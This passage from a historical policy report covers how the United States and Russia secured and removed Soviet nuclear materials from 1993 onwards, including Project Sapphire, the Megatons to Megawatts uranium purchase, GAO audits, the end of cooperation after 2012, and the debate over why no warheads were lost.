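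A scientist who did go abroad could take only part of a weapons programme's knowledge. Much of the skill in making a complicated device is tacit knowledge, which people acquire by working alongside others who already have it. A drawing that gives the shape of a metal part may not show how the metal behaves under the cutting tool, or which of several small faults will ruin a test. Engineers learn such things from failures and may not be able to write them all down.

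The knowledge needed to build a nuclear weapon is also spread over many people. De Andreis and Calogero give the example of the American B-61 bomb. Nearly 570 contractors supplied its roughly 1,800 parts, which workers at nine sites combined into 120 sub-assemblies before the final assembly. Someone who had spent a career on the electrical components would know little about shaping plutonium. A recruit would also arrive without the colleagues, tools and suppliers that had made the old job possible.

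In the early 1990s, American officials reasoned that only a few people could lead a weapons programme, and estimated that around 500 were worth worrying about: 200 nuclear scientists, 200 rocket scientists and 100 specialists in chemistry and biology. Schweitzer thought this was grossly mistaken, because most countries that wanted such weapons already had people to lead their programmes, often graduates of good American and European universities. These countries lacked specialists in particular steps, and above all engineers who had turned a working principle into a usable weapon. He estimated that 60,000 people had that kind of hands-on experience.

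His best example comes from a former germ-weapons laboratory near Moscow that had switched to public health. To infect rats and mice for experiments, its engineers had built nozzles that sprayed bacteria in a mist fine enough to inhale. Producing such a mist over a city is one of the main obstacles to using a biological weapon, and these engineers understood the problem better than many eminent biologists would have.

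Tacit knowledge therefore limits how much one recruit can help a country starting from nothing, but makes that recruit more valuable to a country stuck on a single step. Research from CISAC, a security centre at Stanford University, also concludes that new nuclear and missile states lack tacit knowledge and depend on help from governments such as Pakistan's. Unlike an unemployed physicist, a government can send designs, parts and a team together.

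The case of Vyacheslav Danilenko fits Schweitzer's picture of the narrow specialist. An implosion bomb sets off explosives all round a core of uranium or plutonium at almost the same instant, so that the shock squeezes the core evenly. In November 2011 the IAEA reported strong indications that a foreign expert had helped Iran to develop a system for detonating explosives this way and to measure the results. The agency said he had been in Iran from about 1996 to about 2002, and a member state had told it he had spent much of his career in his own country's nuclear weapons programme. Newspapers identified him as Danilenko, a Soviet-trained specialist who had worked at Chelyabinsk-70.

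Danilenko told the Russian newspaper *Kommersant* that he was not a nuclear physicist and not the founder of Iran's nuclear programme. Even if both statements were true, they would not settle the matter, because the IAEA had not accused him of being either. He said he was in Iran to make nanodiamonds, tiny diamonds that form in an explosion. This is a real industry that he helped pioneer, but it requires much of the same skill in controlling and measuring explosions as weapons work, and he also lectured in Iran on explosion physics.

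Outsiders cannot tell from this what he knew about his hosts' intentions. He may have deliberately helped a bomb programme, or he may have lectured in good faith to people whose purpose he did not suspect. A scientist who suspected nothing could have sincerely told Ball and Gerber's interviewers that he would never work on weapons for Iran.

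## 1993 to 2012: securing and removing the materials

Guards could not stop a specialist like Danilenko from leaving with his knowledge, but thieves had to physically carry uranium out of a site. In 1993 the US Energy Department and the Russian government began working together to make that harder. The US government also arranged to remove some of the material permanently. In 1994 a US team flew nearly 600 kg of HEU out of Kazakhstan, and by 2013 Russia had diluted 500 tonnes of weapons uranium into fuel for American power stations.

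### Three layers of protection

A modern security system has three overlapping layers, which GAO set out in its 1996 audit:

- Physical protection keeps outsiders away from the material and stops anyone from leaving with it. It includes fences with sensors and cameras, armed guards, and portal monitors, which detect radiation from people and vehicles on their way out.
- Material control limits what people on the inside can do. It includes badges, vaults, seals that show tampering, and a rule that two authorised people must be present whenever anyone handles material.
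- Material accounting compares measured stock with the records. American plants could update their accounts within 24 hours, and some within four, while Russian operators had to check hundreds of paper records by hand.

Each layer of security works against different kinds of theft. A portal monitor could have caught Smirnov on his first evening at Luch, and if he had shielded the uranium with lead, a metal detector beside the monitor could have detected it. The two-person rule that Camp suggested might have stopped him before he reached the gate. Guards and cameras help less when a guard is one of the thieves, as at Andreeva Guba, but an inventory check reveals that a fuel rod is missing no matter who took it. Accounting is the slowest layer because it reveals a theft only after the material is gone.

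In 1995 all three layers were weak even in Moscow. At the Kurchatov Institute, a reactor research centre about 10 miles from the Kremlin, GAO's auditors found a crumbling concrete fence with no apparent sensors. An institute official escorted them into a site that held several hundred kilograms of direct-use material. They entered without showing identification and saw one unarmed guard. Russian plants sealed containers with wire and wax, which an insider could remove and replace without a trace.

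The Energy Department's teams usually worked in two stages. They first spent six to twelve months on simple "rapid upgrades", bricking up windows, strengthening doors and locks, improving seals and introducing the two-person rule. They then spent another 18 to 24 months on "comprehensive upgrades", adding motion detectors, closed-circuit television, central alarm stations and computerised inventories with a bar code on each container.

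Some of the best work was crude, such as the interlocking one-ton concrete blocks that teams at Mayak laid over trenches holding more than 5,000 containers of plutonium. By February 2001 the blocks covered more than 15 tonnes of plutonium, enough for nearly 1,900 bombs at the IAEA's figure of 8 kg per bomb.

GAO reported in 2001 that the department had set security standards below American ones and aimed first to stop single employees and small criminal groups. Protecting against terrorists with explosives would have cost more per site, so the budget would have covered less material.

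### Two routes into the plants

The first route ran between governments. Under agreements signed from 1993 onwards, the Pentagon's Nunn–Lugar budget paid for security upgrades in Russia, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus. The second route began in April 1994, when the Energy Department let its national laboratories sign contracts directly with Russian institutes. GAO compared their spending up to the end of fiscal year 1995:

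| | Between governments | Between laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| Committed | $59.2 million | $17.1 million |
| Spent | $3.8 million | $14.3 million |
| Share spent | 6 percent | 84 percent |

The government route stalled mainly over access. In March 1994 the Americans proposed starting at two plants that made HEU fuel. Minatom refused, saying that both sides first needed practice on less sensitive low-enriched uranium. The Americans settled for a low-enriched fuel line at Elektrostal, near Moscow. Their equipment also protected some HEU, which another fuel line in the same building used. That summer Minatom turned down a plan for quick fixes at key sites, and it did not agree to open five important ones until January 1995.

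Pentagon officials also blamed the programme's own rules. The agreements gave Americans the right to audit any site that received aid, and required them to buy American goods and services wherever feasible. Within Russia, Minatom was resisting the new nuclear regulator, Gosatomnadzor, whose authority was not backed by legislation.

The laboratories avoided most of these obstacles. Their contracts did not depend on the formal agreements, and they could buy Russian equipment. They paid for each piece of work once American specialists had checked it, instead of relying on a general right to audit. The Energy Department advanced $8.2 million of its own money while it waited for a transfer from the Pentagon.

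The laboratories also started where they were welcome. Their first pilot project was at the Kurchatov Institute, which answered directly to the Russian government and not to Minatom. They installed a fence, sensors, a portal monitor and a computerised accounting system at a reactor site there that held about 80 kg of direct-use material. In March 1995 they demonstrated a complete accounting system at Arzamas-16. The system protected no material at the time, but the demonstration made other weapons plants more interested in joining. Managers at Chelyabinsk-70 were worried about who could get into a key site, and from June it had American portal monitors at its entrances. Engineers at two weapons laboratories could discuss a faulty seal as a shared technical problem, even though their ministries had to treat visits between the laboratories as a question of state secrets.

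The comparison is somewhat unfair to the government route, and Defense Department officials objected to it, saying that the two programmes complemented each other. The government programme covered four countries and was also helping them write regulations. GAO had earlier found that the value of work done on Nunn–Lugar projects was almost double the recorded spending. Even doubling the $3.8 million, however, raises the share to only 13 percent. Most of the laboratories' budget also came from Nunn–Lugar funds, so the source of the money does not explain the difference.

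In September 1995 President Clinton moved the government programme from the Pentagon to the Energy Department and directed the department to plan upgrades at every site by 2002. The department expected the work to cost $400 million.

### Project Sapphire

Removing all the nuclear material from a site ends the need to guard it. In the early 1990s the Ulba Metallurgical Plant at Ust-Kamenogorsk, in eastern Kazakhstan, had almost 600 kg of HEU in its warehouses, left over from making fuel for a secret class of Soviet submarine. The plant was nearly bankrupt and its staff had gone months without pay.

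Kassenova (2022) describes in *Project Sapphire* how the Kazakh government, which had no use for the uranium, decided to offer it to the United States. In September 1993 the plant's director, Vitalii Mette, met the American diplomat Andy Weber in the office of a hunting-equipment company. Mette told him he had uranium but did not say how much or what kind. In December his messenger handed Weber a note that read "U235, 90 percent, 600 kilos".

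The State Department asked for more information and then took no further action for a month. It was busy with Ukraine's warheads and North Korea, and nobody had a procedure for such a removal. Some American officials wanted Russia to take the uranium back, but Russian leaders showed no interest. Kassenova thinks Moscow's nuclear officials may have forgotten about the uranium.

In March 1994 Weber and Elwood Gift, an engineer from the Oak Ridge laboratory in Tennessee, visited the plant to see the uranium, according to the National Security Archive (2014). A team of 31 Americans followed in October on three C-5 military transport planes. DTRA's *Project Sapphire After Action Report*, a once-secret Pentagon document, records that they found metal chunks, oxide pellets, rods of uranium mixed with beryllium, and contaminated graphite, 2,200 kg in all. The team worked twelve hours a day, six days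 a week, to move the material from 1,032 assorted containers into 448 standard ones.

The technicians were skilled at handling uranium but careless about secrecy. They discussed classified details at their hotel within earshot of foreigners and phoned home on the local network. One plant employee took two of the technicians into a building where beryllium and uranium were burning. The Pentagon had ordered five planes for the return trip, but only three reached Turkey, and no one could explain what had happened to the other two. After several days of bad weather and mechanical faults, trucks carried the uranium to the airport over black ice at three in the morning. The planes flew non-stop to Delaware on 20 and 21 November, refuelling three times in the air.

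The quantity is a little uncertain. The after-action report gives roughly 600 kg of uranium-235, while the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Ulba Metallurgical Plant* gives 581 kg of HEU, which at 90 percent enrichment would contain only 523 kg of uranium-235. Even the lower figure is enough for 23 bombs and is about fourteen times the total of all the known thefts on Potter and Sokova's list.

The United States paid Kazakhstan in cash, medical aid, computers and security equipment. The removal worked because Kazakhstan wanted to be rid of the uranium and Russia did not object. These conditions rarely held for material inside Russia. More than thirty years later, according to RFE/RL's *Project Sapphire*, Kazakhstan offered to store Iran's enriched uranium at the same plant as part of a peace deal with Washington.

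### The purchase of 500 tonnes of warhead uranium

Russia's own surplus was far too large to fly out. In 1991 the American physicist Thomas Neff suggested that the United States buy it as reactor fuel. The two governments signed an agreement in February 1993, and the American company USEC and its Russian counterpart Tenex signed the contract in January 1994. Russia would dilute 500 tonnes of HEU from its weapons over twenty years, and USEC would sell the diluted uranium to power stations. Viktor Mikhailov, the head of Minatom, signed with misgivings and suggested that the Americans were taking advantage of Russia's situation, according to an embassy cable published by the National Security Archive.

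Dilution works because weapons uranium and reactor fuel differ in their share of uranium-235. One kilogram at 90 percent contains 900 grams of it, while a kilogram of natural uranium contains about 7 grams. To make fuel at 4.5 percent, which is 45 grams per kilogram, a plant mixes in x kilograms of natural uranium so that:

900 + 7x = 45 × (1 + x)

Mixing each kilogram of weapons uranium with 22.5 kg of blending material makes 23.5 kg of fuel, so 500 tonnes of weapons uranium would make about 11,750 tonnes.

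The actual output was larger. Occupational Health & Safety's *Final Shipment Completes Megatons to Megawatts Program* (2013) reports more than 14,000 tonnes, or at least 28 kg of fuel for each kilogram of HEU. At 28 kg, the fuel would average 3.9 percent enrichment if the plants diluted the HEU with natural uranium, and 4.7 percent if they used uranium already enriched to 1.5 percent, both ordinary levels for reactor fuel. The 25 kg of HEU that the IAEA treats as enough for a bomb would become about 700 kg of fuel. Reversing the process would require an enrichment plant, which a government might have but a thief would not.

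The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Last HEU-LEU program shipment to leave Russia* (2013) describes the 500 tonnes as equivalent to about 20,000 weapons. That is exactly 25 kg per weapon, so the number was probably calculated from the tonnage, not from a count of dismantled warheads. The agreement let each government monitor the work in the other's country. The first fuel went to the United States in 1995. The last left St Petersburg on 14 November 2013, as RFE/RL reported, and reached Baltimore on 10 December.

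The deal largely paid for itself. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *A Transparent Success* (2013) reports that the fuel supplied about 10 percent of American electricity. USEC paid $8 billion for it, while the Russian news agency RIA Novosti, cited in *Warheads-for-fuel U.S.-Russian program completed* (2013), says Russia earned $17 billion. World Nuclear News' *Megatons to Megawatts program concludes* explains that the Americans also gave Russia natural uranium in return, which Russia could use or sell. That uranium may account for the difference between the two figures.

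The purchase disposed of over 40 percent of the 1,200 tonnes of HEU that GAO estimated the Soviet Union had produced, far more than any other programme. But it took twenty years, and the uranium came from warheads and was probably better guarded than the stocks at research institutes where most of the known thieves had worked.

From 1999 the Energy Department tried a similar approach at the institutes, paying for HEU to be moved into fewer buildings and diluted. It hoped to empty 50 buildings and five sites by 2010. GAO found that by December 2000 Russian plants had diluted 1.6 tonnes under the scheme but had not emptied any buildings. Staff who worked with nuclear material got higher pay, longer holidays and early retirement. Institutes also expected more American money if they kept their HEU, so the security programme gave them a reason to keep it. Some institutes consolidated outside the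 scheme. Luch, where Smirnov had worked, cut its buildings with nuclear material from 28 to 4.

### How the audits counted progress

GAO checked the upgrades repeatedly, but the totals in its audits are hard to compare because the Energy Department kept changing what it counted.

| Audit | Buildings covered | Total | Counted as improved | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Russia and seven other former Soviet states | 332 | 113 | 113 |
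| 2001 | Russia only | 252 | 115 | 81 |
| 2007 | Russia and other countries | 210 | 175 | 124 |

By February 2000 the department had equipped about a third of the 332 buildings, but those buildings held only 50 of the roughly 650 tonnes of material at risk. GAO explained that the teams had begun with civilian institutes near Moscow and St Petersburg because those were easier for thieves to reach, had already had thefts and were willing to let Americans in. More than 90 percent of the material was in the weapons complex, where only 11 of 171 buildings were finished. Of the 332 buildings, 126 held no weapons material but supported the work of those that did.

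A year later, finished systems covered 86 of 603 tonnes. The total counted as protected had almost quadrupled, to 192 tonnes, mostly because it now included 106 tonnes in buildings with only rapid upgrades.

In 2006 the department switched from reporting the share of material secured to reporting the number of buildings secured. It counted a building as secured once the rapid upgrades were in, even if it planned much more work there. By that definition, it had secured 83 percent of the buildings by the end of fiscal year 2006. But only 59 percent were finished, and the 175 secured buildings held about 300 tonnes of material, half of the estimated 600.

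The definition mattered because rapid upgrades did little to prevent theft by insiders. The Energy Department's nuclear security agency considered this the greatest threat, yet most of the measures against it, such as computerised inventories and bar codes, came in the second stage. All 51 unfinished buildings were in the weapons complex. When GAO raised the problem with the definition in 2007, the department agreed that its metric could confuse people and promised to change it, but the budget request it sent to Congress that February still used the old one.

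By 2007 the Energy and Defense Departments had spent about $920 million on the security of Russian warheads and had upgraded 62 of 97 planned sites. Only 17 of the 62 were permanent stores, and the other 45 were temporary sites, such as rail transfer points and submarine piers. At 21 sites the Energy Department had installed rapid upgrades and planned no further work, because American policy from 2003 generally ruled out helping operational bases in case the help strengthened Russia's forces.

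### Buildings the Americans could not enter

In 2001 US teams had no physical access to 104 of the 252 Russian buildings on their list, including 93 in the weapons complex. Russian law made the design and security of such buildings a state secret. The Americans wanted to see what they were protecting so that they could choose the right equipment and check that the Russians used it properly.

The work went badly when the team lacked access. At Sarov, the team gave the staff equipment to install themselves and could not tell which buildings had received it. In September 1999, the Energy Department stopped signing new contracts at Sarov, Snezhinsk and the four plants that assembled and dismantled warheads.

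The Russian Navy was easier to work with. Thefts by sailors had convinced its commanders that the danger was real, and the Energy Department sent the same few people each time, never more than four. The navy admitted them to every building on the 2001 list that held reactor fuel. It moved the Northern Fleet's fuel from scattered stores to a single site near Murmansk that the Americans had helped expand and protect.

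The department later offered Minatom similar arrangements, with small visiting teams, photographs or remote cameras in place of full access. By 2007 it had used these methods to gain access to almost all of the 20 sites on a joint list. The list excluded two warhead assembly plants that the department believed held hundreds of tonnes of weapons-usable material. In November 2004 the department had shown senior Russian officials around Pantex, the American equivalent in Texas, but Rosatom, Minatom's successor, would not return the invitation. Rosatom also refused help that required no access. Its officials may have had their own security arrangements that they considered adequate, but the Americans could not verify this.

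### Rising costs and doubtful upkeep

By 2000 the Energy Department had spent more than the $400 million it had planned, and that year it raised its estimate to $2.2 billion, with work continuing until 2020. It explained that there were far more buildings than it had expected, that access problems had delayed the work, and that the Russian economy had not recovered by 2000 as the department had assumed. The original estimate had been for installing the systems, while the new one also covered other tasks, including $712 million to keep the systems running.

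According to GAO, the national laboratories reported spending 57 percent of the programme's money in the United States from 1996 to 1999, mostly on their own staff. The share spent abroad rose from 29 to 49 percent over those years, and the programme's deputy director said he wanted it to rise further. An unknown amount went to Russian taxes, including nearly $1 million from one $6 million contract, until a 1999 law exempted most foreign aid.

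The systems the teams installed generally worked when new. A panel of American laboratory experts reviewed 30 sites in 1999 and 2000 and found that the systems reduced the risk at 22. But the panel relied mainly on documents and interviews, and GAO's auditors saw problems at three of the nine sites they visited. One site had left the gate to its central store open and unattended so that staff would not have to use the combination locks. At another, guards ignored the metal detectors when visitors set them off, and the portal monitors were not working. A third had left some of its new, heavy containers empty and was still using the old ones.

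GAO recommended long-term monitoring of the installed systems, and the Energy Department agreed. The department developed a network of video cameras to let Russian officials check whether guards were at their posts and following procedures. Rosatom would not accept the cameras at its sites, and by 2007 the department had spent about $270,000 storing 367 of them and other unused equipment. One site where the department had finished work in 1998 shut the Americans out from 1999 to 2002. When they returned, the equipment was in such disrepair that fixing and replacing it cost about $800,000.

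Russian officials disagreed about who should pay for upkeep. Rosatom's deputy head said in September 2006 that Russia no longer needed American help and found it easier to pay for its own nuclear security. But managers at three of the four civilian institutes that GAO visited feared they could not afford to maintain their security systems once American funding stopped. Both views could be right, because the state had grown richer while some institutes received no regular money for security.

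Congress had told the Energy Department to leave Russia with a security system that Russia could run alone by January 2013. In December 2010 GAO judged that the department would probably miss the deadline, because some sites still had gaps in their defences against insiders and outsiders. Congress extended the programme to January 2018. In October 2012 the Energy Department's nuclear security agency and Rosatom signed a new plan that listed the remaining work, building by building, through December 2017.

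## 2012 to 2026: the end of cooperation and the dispute over what it achieved

In the same month that Rosatom signed the plan for work through 2017, the Russian government turned down an American proposal to renew the agreement behind the Nunn–Lugar programmes. Presidents Bush and Yeltsin had signed the agreement in June 1992, and it gave visiting Americans the legal protections they needed to work in Russia. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2022) quotes the Russian explanation that the programme was "not consistent with our ideas" about further cooperation. Just over two years later, almost all the joint work inside Russia had stopped.

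### How the cooperation ended

Russia began to pull back before 2012. In 2010 President Dmitry Medvedev ordered Russia to withdraw from the International Science and Technology Center, which had paid former weapons scientists since 1994. The centre later moved from Moscow to Kazakhstan. Michael Krepon, in *Nunn-Lugar, R.I.P*, argues that the American programmes were possible only while Moscow was "a supplicant" and Washington felt generous towards a beaten rival. By 2012 Russia was much richer and no longer wanted to look like an aid recipient.

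The old agreement expired in June 2013. Three days earlier, Presidents Barack Obama and Vladimir Putin had agreed on a narrower arrangement, based on a 2003 multilateral agreement about nuclear environmental projects. The new arrangement let the Energy Department continue working with Rosatom. Joint work with the Russian Defence Ministry ended, according to the Belfer Center's *Rebuilding U.S.-Russian Nuclear Security Cooperation*, and Russia took over dismantling its own missiles, bombers and chemical weapons and paying for the work.

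Russia annexed Crimea in March 2014, and the American sanctions that followed cut off joint work on nuclear energy and nuclear science. At a meeting in Moscow that December, Russian officials told the Americans that cooperation with Rosatom was over, Arms Control Today (2015) reported. The United States would stop paying for upgrades at eight Rosatom sites with weapons-usable material and for radiation detectors at Russian ports, airports and border crossings. That month, Congress withheld the $92.3 million the Energy Department had requested to secure Russian nuclear material in 2015.

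The Belfer Center's *Russia puts positive spin on nuclear security cooperation* describes how Rosatom blamed the sanctions and said it would return to the work on the basis of equality. Matthew Bunn, a Harvard nuclear security expert quoted by PRI (2015), thought the quarrel over Ukraine had made it politically impossible for Russian leaders to present their country as too weak to manage its own material. The two governments had never shared a view of the problem. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, writes in CISAC's *Nuclear cooperation essential* that Washington saw Russia's nuclear complex as "an inheritance from hell".

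The crisis over Ukraine cannot fully explain the end of cooperation, because Russia refused to renew the agreement 17 months before it annexed Crimea. But the crisis abruptly ended a gradual handover. The Americans had expected to keep helping Russian sites maintain their security systems until January 2018, and they lost access three years early.

A few joint projects survived. The two countries continued to remove Russian-origin HEU from other countries, including Uzbekistan, Kazakhstan and Georgia, and American specialists kept advising Russia's civilian nuclear regulator. But in October 2016, Russia suspended a 2013 agreement on nuclear research and ended a joint project to convert research reactors to fuel that could not be used in a bomb (International Panel on Fissile Materials, *Russia suspends cooperation agreement with the United States and ends reactor conversion*, 2016).

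Little cooperation remained by the time Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Since 2005 the Pentagon had spent some of its threat-reduction money on helping Ukrainian laboratories detect dangerous diseases. Russia used this history as propaganda, accusing Ukraine of running a secret biological weapons programme with American support. Until 2014, the same American programme had also worked in laboratories owned by the Russian government.

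### The American programme in 2026

The Pentagon's Cooperative Threat Reduction programme still exists but now covers nuclear, chemical and biological threats worldwide. Congress allowed the first work outside the former Soviet Union in 2004 as an exception, and made it routine in 2008. The Pentagon's *FY2027 Security Cooperation Justification Book* gives the programme's budget as $282.8 million for fiscal year 2026 and requests $221.3 million for 2027, a cut of 22 percent.

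In July 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved the requested amount, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Summary* (2026). This was about 0.02 percent of that year's $1.15 trillion defence request, whereas the $500 million that the Senate approved in 1991 was about 0.17 percent. In the same bill, the committee asks for a briefing on reopening missile tubes that the US Navy had closed on its submarines, now that the New START treaty with Russia has expired.

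The work has moved far from Soviet warheads. In August 2026 the Energy Department's nuclear security agency, NNSA, announced that it and the Pentagon's threat reduction agency had removed a radioactive cobalt-60 source from a facility in Guatemala (NNSA 2026). Cobalt-60 could contaminate a neighbourhood, but nobody can make a nuclear bomb from it. Access remains a problem in some places where the danger is greater. GAO's *Overseas Nuclear Material Security* (2023) examined 23 American programmes and found that poor relations with certain governments limited the work in countries with known security risks.

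### The 2020 audit

GAO published its last detailed review of the Russian work in February 2020. The Energy Department had spent more than $1 billion over two decades to secure nuclear material in Russia. The auditors concentrated on the 25 sites where the department had been working in 2010, seven of them in the weapons complex. The department had completed many, but not all, of its planned upgrades there when cooperation ended. Officials and specialists told GAO that the work had significantly improved security.

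The amount of work left undone is unclear because NNSA could not give the auditors complete records. One team estimated that 90 percent of the projects at its site were finished, but other sites had made less progress. At one, several kilometres of new fence, guard towers and sensors were unfinished. Another lost a $1 million project to move the guards' building so that they could respond faster, and a $300,000 update to its alarm station software. The Americans had already set aside the money for both, but the Russians ended cooperation before signing.

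American teams had also rated each site's ability to maintain its own security in seven areas, including training, repairs and regular equipment tests. Between the 2010 audit and the final assessments, most of which took place from 2012 to 2014, the number of high ratings rose by about half and the number of low ratings fell by about half. Many sites still had some low ratings, and some of the earliest American cameras and monitors were already obsolete.

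Since then, almost no Americans have been inside the sites, so the most recent direct observations date mainly from 2014 or earlier. The Russian government refused GAO's requests for interviews. Congress has also made contact harder by largely barring NNSA from funding new work in Russia since fiscal year 2015. The Energy Secretary could waive the ban but had never done so by the time of the audit. By then, Congress had tightened the conditions so that a waiver required an urgent nuclear threat in Russia and the agreement of the Secretaries of Defense and State.

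The outside experts GAO interviewed considered theft by insiders the greatest danger. They thought Russian managers were probably maintaining defences against outside attack but neglecting measures to catch dishonest employees. One expert said the security services had tightened their control of the closed cities, which may have reduced the insider threat for now. The same expert feared that sites would come to rely on guards and let material accounting fall behind, which would be a return to the Soviet practice of monitoring people more closely than uranium.

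There were only six of these experts, and they had little recent information from inside the sites. GAO's conversations with government specialists about the threat were classified, and the CIA did not provide the information GAO requested. The audit therefore gives good reasons for concern but cannot show whether security has got worse. This matters because Russia held at least 617 tonnes of HEU and 120 tonnes of plutonium, according to a 2013 estimate. That is enough for almost 40,000 bombs, using the IAEA's figures of 25 kg of HEU or 8 kg of plutonium per bomb.

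### How much the absence of lost warheads proves

As far as anyone knows, the worst fears of 1991 did not come true. Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist who worked on Ukraine's disarmament as an Assistant Secretary of Defense, compares the outcome with Dick Cheney's figure of 250 lost warheads. *What Happened to the Soviet Superpower's Nuclear Arsenal?* (Allison, 2012) reports that nobody had found a single Soviet weapon in another country or on the black market. In a later essay, he calls the result nearly miraculous.

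If each of Cheney's 25,000 warheads had run an independent 1 percent risk of being lost, the chance of losing none would have been practically zero. Under a common statistical rule, when nothing goes wrong in n independent trials, the true risk per trial is very probably below 3/n. For 25,000 warheads, that limit is about 1 in 8,300.

But the risks were not independent, because the warheads all depended on the same army. If it had broken up, hundreds might have disappeared together. On this view, the Soviet collapse was closer to one trial than to 25,000. Even with a 50 percent risk of disaster, a single collapse would turn out well half the time, so the good outcome doesn't rule out a very high risk beforehand. The record shows that 1 percent was far too high for a collapse in which the army held together, but it provides little evidence about how likely the army was to hold.

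### Six explanations

Several explanations of the outcome are compatible with one another, but they imply different things about when losses should have happened.

| Explanation | What it predicts about timing |
|---|---|
| The Russian state kept its custodians | Few losses even before aid arrived, except where central authority broke down |
| The army withdrew the warheads early | The danger outside Russia ends once the warheads leave, while the danger inside Russia continues |
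| Buyers were few and bombs are hard to build | Thieves fail to find customers from the start, and thefts decline as others learn of this |
| American money and contact helped | Thefts decline as upgrades spread, first at the upgraded sites |
| Luck | Narrow escapes with no clear pattern |
| Some losses are still undiscovered | Material stolen in the 1990s turns up years later |

#### Custodians and early withdrawal

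People who took part in the work usually credit first the Russians who had custody of the weapons and materials. In the Associated Press' *How Threat Of Loose Soviet Nukes Was Avoided* (2012), former senior officials credit the honesty and professionalism of Russian officers, as well as the shared priorities of Moscow and Washington and billions of dollars from American taxpayers. Hecker, quoted in Arms Control Wonk (2018), likewise credits the professionalism and patriotism of Russian nuclear workers, and timely American help.

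The dates fit this explanation well for the warheads. Soviet custodial troops finished bringing the tactical weapons back to Russia in May 1992, before American aid could have made much difference. Allison says 14,000 of them came from outside Russia, which may be too high, since Norris counted only about 15,000 tactical warheads in the whole arsenal. According to the National Security Archive's *3429 Soviet Nuclear Warheads Outside Russia at End of USSR in 1991* (2016), the CIA had judged in September 1991 that controls were generally adequate unless there was a major crisis such as a nationwide civil war, which did not happen.

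The early withdrawal of weapons from the other republics solved only part of the problem, because thousands of them arrived in a disorganised Russia that already had hundreds of tonnes of nuclear material at scores of sites. Allison considers preventing theft there "orders of magnitude" harder than the withdrawal.

Professional pride explains less about what happened to the materials. Viktor Mikhailov, the head of Minatom, told Yeltsin in July 1993 that the two weapons design laboratories had not paid that month's salaries. Two years later, the chairman of a parliamentary subcommittee wrote that nuclear specialists were "driven to desperation". Most of them evidently stayed honest, but a plant that employs thousands can lose uranium to one dishonest or frightened worker. A Russian military investigator in the Sevmorput theft case said the uranium was easier to steal than potatoes.

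#### Missing buyers

Allison believes that a stolen tactical warhead would have had many eager buyers, including hostile governments and terrorist groups. He may be right about complete weapons, but the known thieves of uranium and plutonium had great trouble finding any buyers other than undercover police. Even a real buyer would have had to collect many small lots, often of different enrichments, and would have needed people who could turn them into a working bomb.

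This explanation fits the decline in known thefts after the mid-1990s. Smirnov got his idea from a newspaper story about stolen uranium, and later stories about arrests and failed sales could have discouraged imitators. But the known cases are mostly failures, so they may make buyers look scarcer than they were.

#### American aid

Thefts declined well before American-funded upgrades covered most of the nuclear material, which casts doubt on the claim that American aid stopped them. Ten of the thirteen cases that the Center for Nonproliferation Studies confirmed had come to light by June 1995. By the end of that September, the two American programs working with the plants had spent a total of only $18.1 million on securing materials. Even in February 2000, the buildings with completed upgrades held only about 8 percent of the material at risk.

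The share of material protected may understate the effect of the early work, because the teams began with the civilian institutes most exposed to theft. A few portal monitors there could have prevented more thefts than the same equipment in a remote closed city. The upgrades may also help explain why thefts stayed rare after Russia's financial crisis of August 1998, when desperate workers again had reason to steal. Comparing attempted thefts at each site before and after its upgrade would measure the effect better, but Russian records of thefts are too poor to allow it.

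The aid had a different role in Ukraine, where it was meant to persuade the government to give up its strategic warheads. Konstantin Morozov, Ukraine's defence minister at the time, later gave Allison his three main reasons for the decision: the unpredictable consequences of claiming command of the weapons, the lack of technical preparation for maintaining them, and the need to comply with the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Money was not among them, though a former minister might be reluctant to say that his country disarmed for money.

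Threats mattered as well. Allison repeatedly told Ukrainian officials that if he were advising the Russian General Staff and thought Ukraine was about to take control of the missiles, he would recommend attacking them. The American government also used its influence over loans from the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund. The effect of the Nunn–Lugar money is hard to separate from the effect of this pressure.

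#### Luck and losses not yet discovered

Luck decided some cases. Smirnov was caught because he happened to be standing with neighbours the police were after, and an anonymous caller told the Czech police which car to search. But luck does not explain why so few kilograms of nuclear material turned up in three decades. The number of chance discoveries also suggests that some thieves were never caught.

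Undiscovered losses are therefore hard to rule out. In *Epilogue*, Hecker (2023) describes the loss of nuclear material as minimal, but he can only be counting losses that somebody noticed, and many Soviet plants had never taken a full inventory. Some stolen uranium did surface years after the Soviet collapse, as the explanation predicts. Georgian police seized HEU in 2006, and the 2011 case in Moldova suggested that a seller still had more, although neither seizure shows when the uranium was stolen.

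A missing warhead is less likely than missing uranium to still be dangerous, because any Soviet warhead would be far past its service life, while uranium in a sealed container lasts much longer.

The survival of the army's chain of command best explains why the warheads stayed under control. For nuclear materials in the early 1990s, the shortage of buyers probably mattered more than foreign aid. The American upgrades probably mattered more from the late 1990s, once they had reached more sites.

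### The case for the programmes

The National Security Archive, a research group in Washington that collects declassified documents, calls Nunn–Lugar a "towering success" in an otherwise disappointing relationship between the United States and Russia. It says the programme was the key to avoiding "a nuclear Yugoslavia", meaning the violent break-up of a state with nuclear weapons. Krepon calls it the most important American effort to reduce nuclear dangers after the Cold War. In his view, the photographs and news stories of American visitors watching the demolition never showed how unprecedented the work was.

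By May 2013, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the programme had helped to deactivate 7,616 warheads and destroy 926 intercontinental missiles, 155 bombers and 33 missile submarines. It had also paid for more than 600 shipments of warheads to safer storage or to dismantling plants. The treaties already required Russia to destroy many of the missiles and bombers, so these totals do not show how many would have survived without American money. But in the 1990s the Russian government could not pay its weapons designers, and it would have struggled to destroy missiles on schedule without help.

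Much of the praise comes from people who worked on the programmes or had ties to them. Nunn and his organisation, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, supported the National Security Archive's research. Hecker's laboratory worked with its Russian counterparts. Allison, Bunn and Tobey responded to the end of cooperation from Harvard's Belfer Center, which had been closely involved from the beginning. These people know the history well, but they also have reasons to think the effort was worthwhile.

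The best evidence for the programmes is what they permanently removed. The destroyed silos no longer need guards, the uranium that left Kazakhstan in 1994 can no longer be stolen there, and dishonest employees can no longer take the 500 tonnes of weapons uranium that Russia turned into reactor fuel. These results do not depend on American access to Russia, whereas a camera that the Energy Department installed in 2005 is useful only if someone still maintains it and watches the screen.

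### The case against

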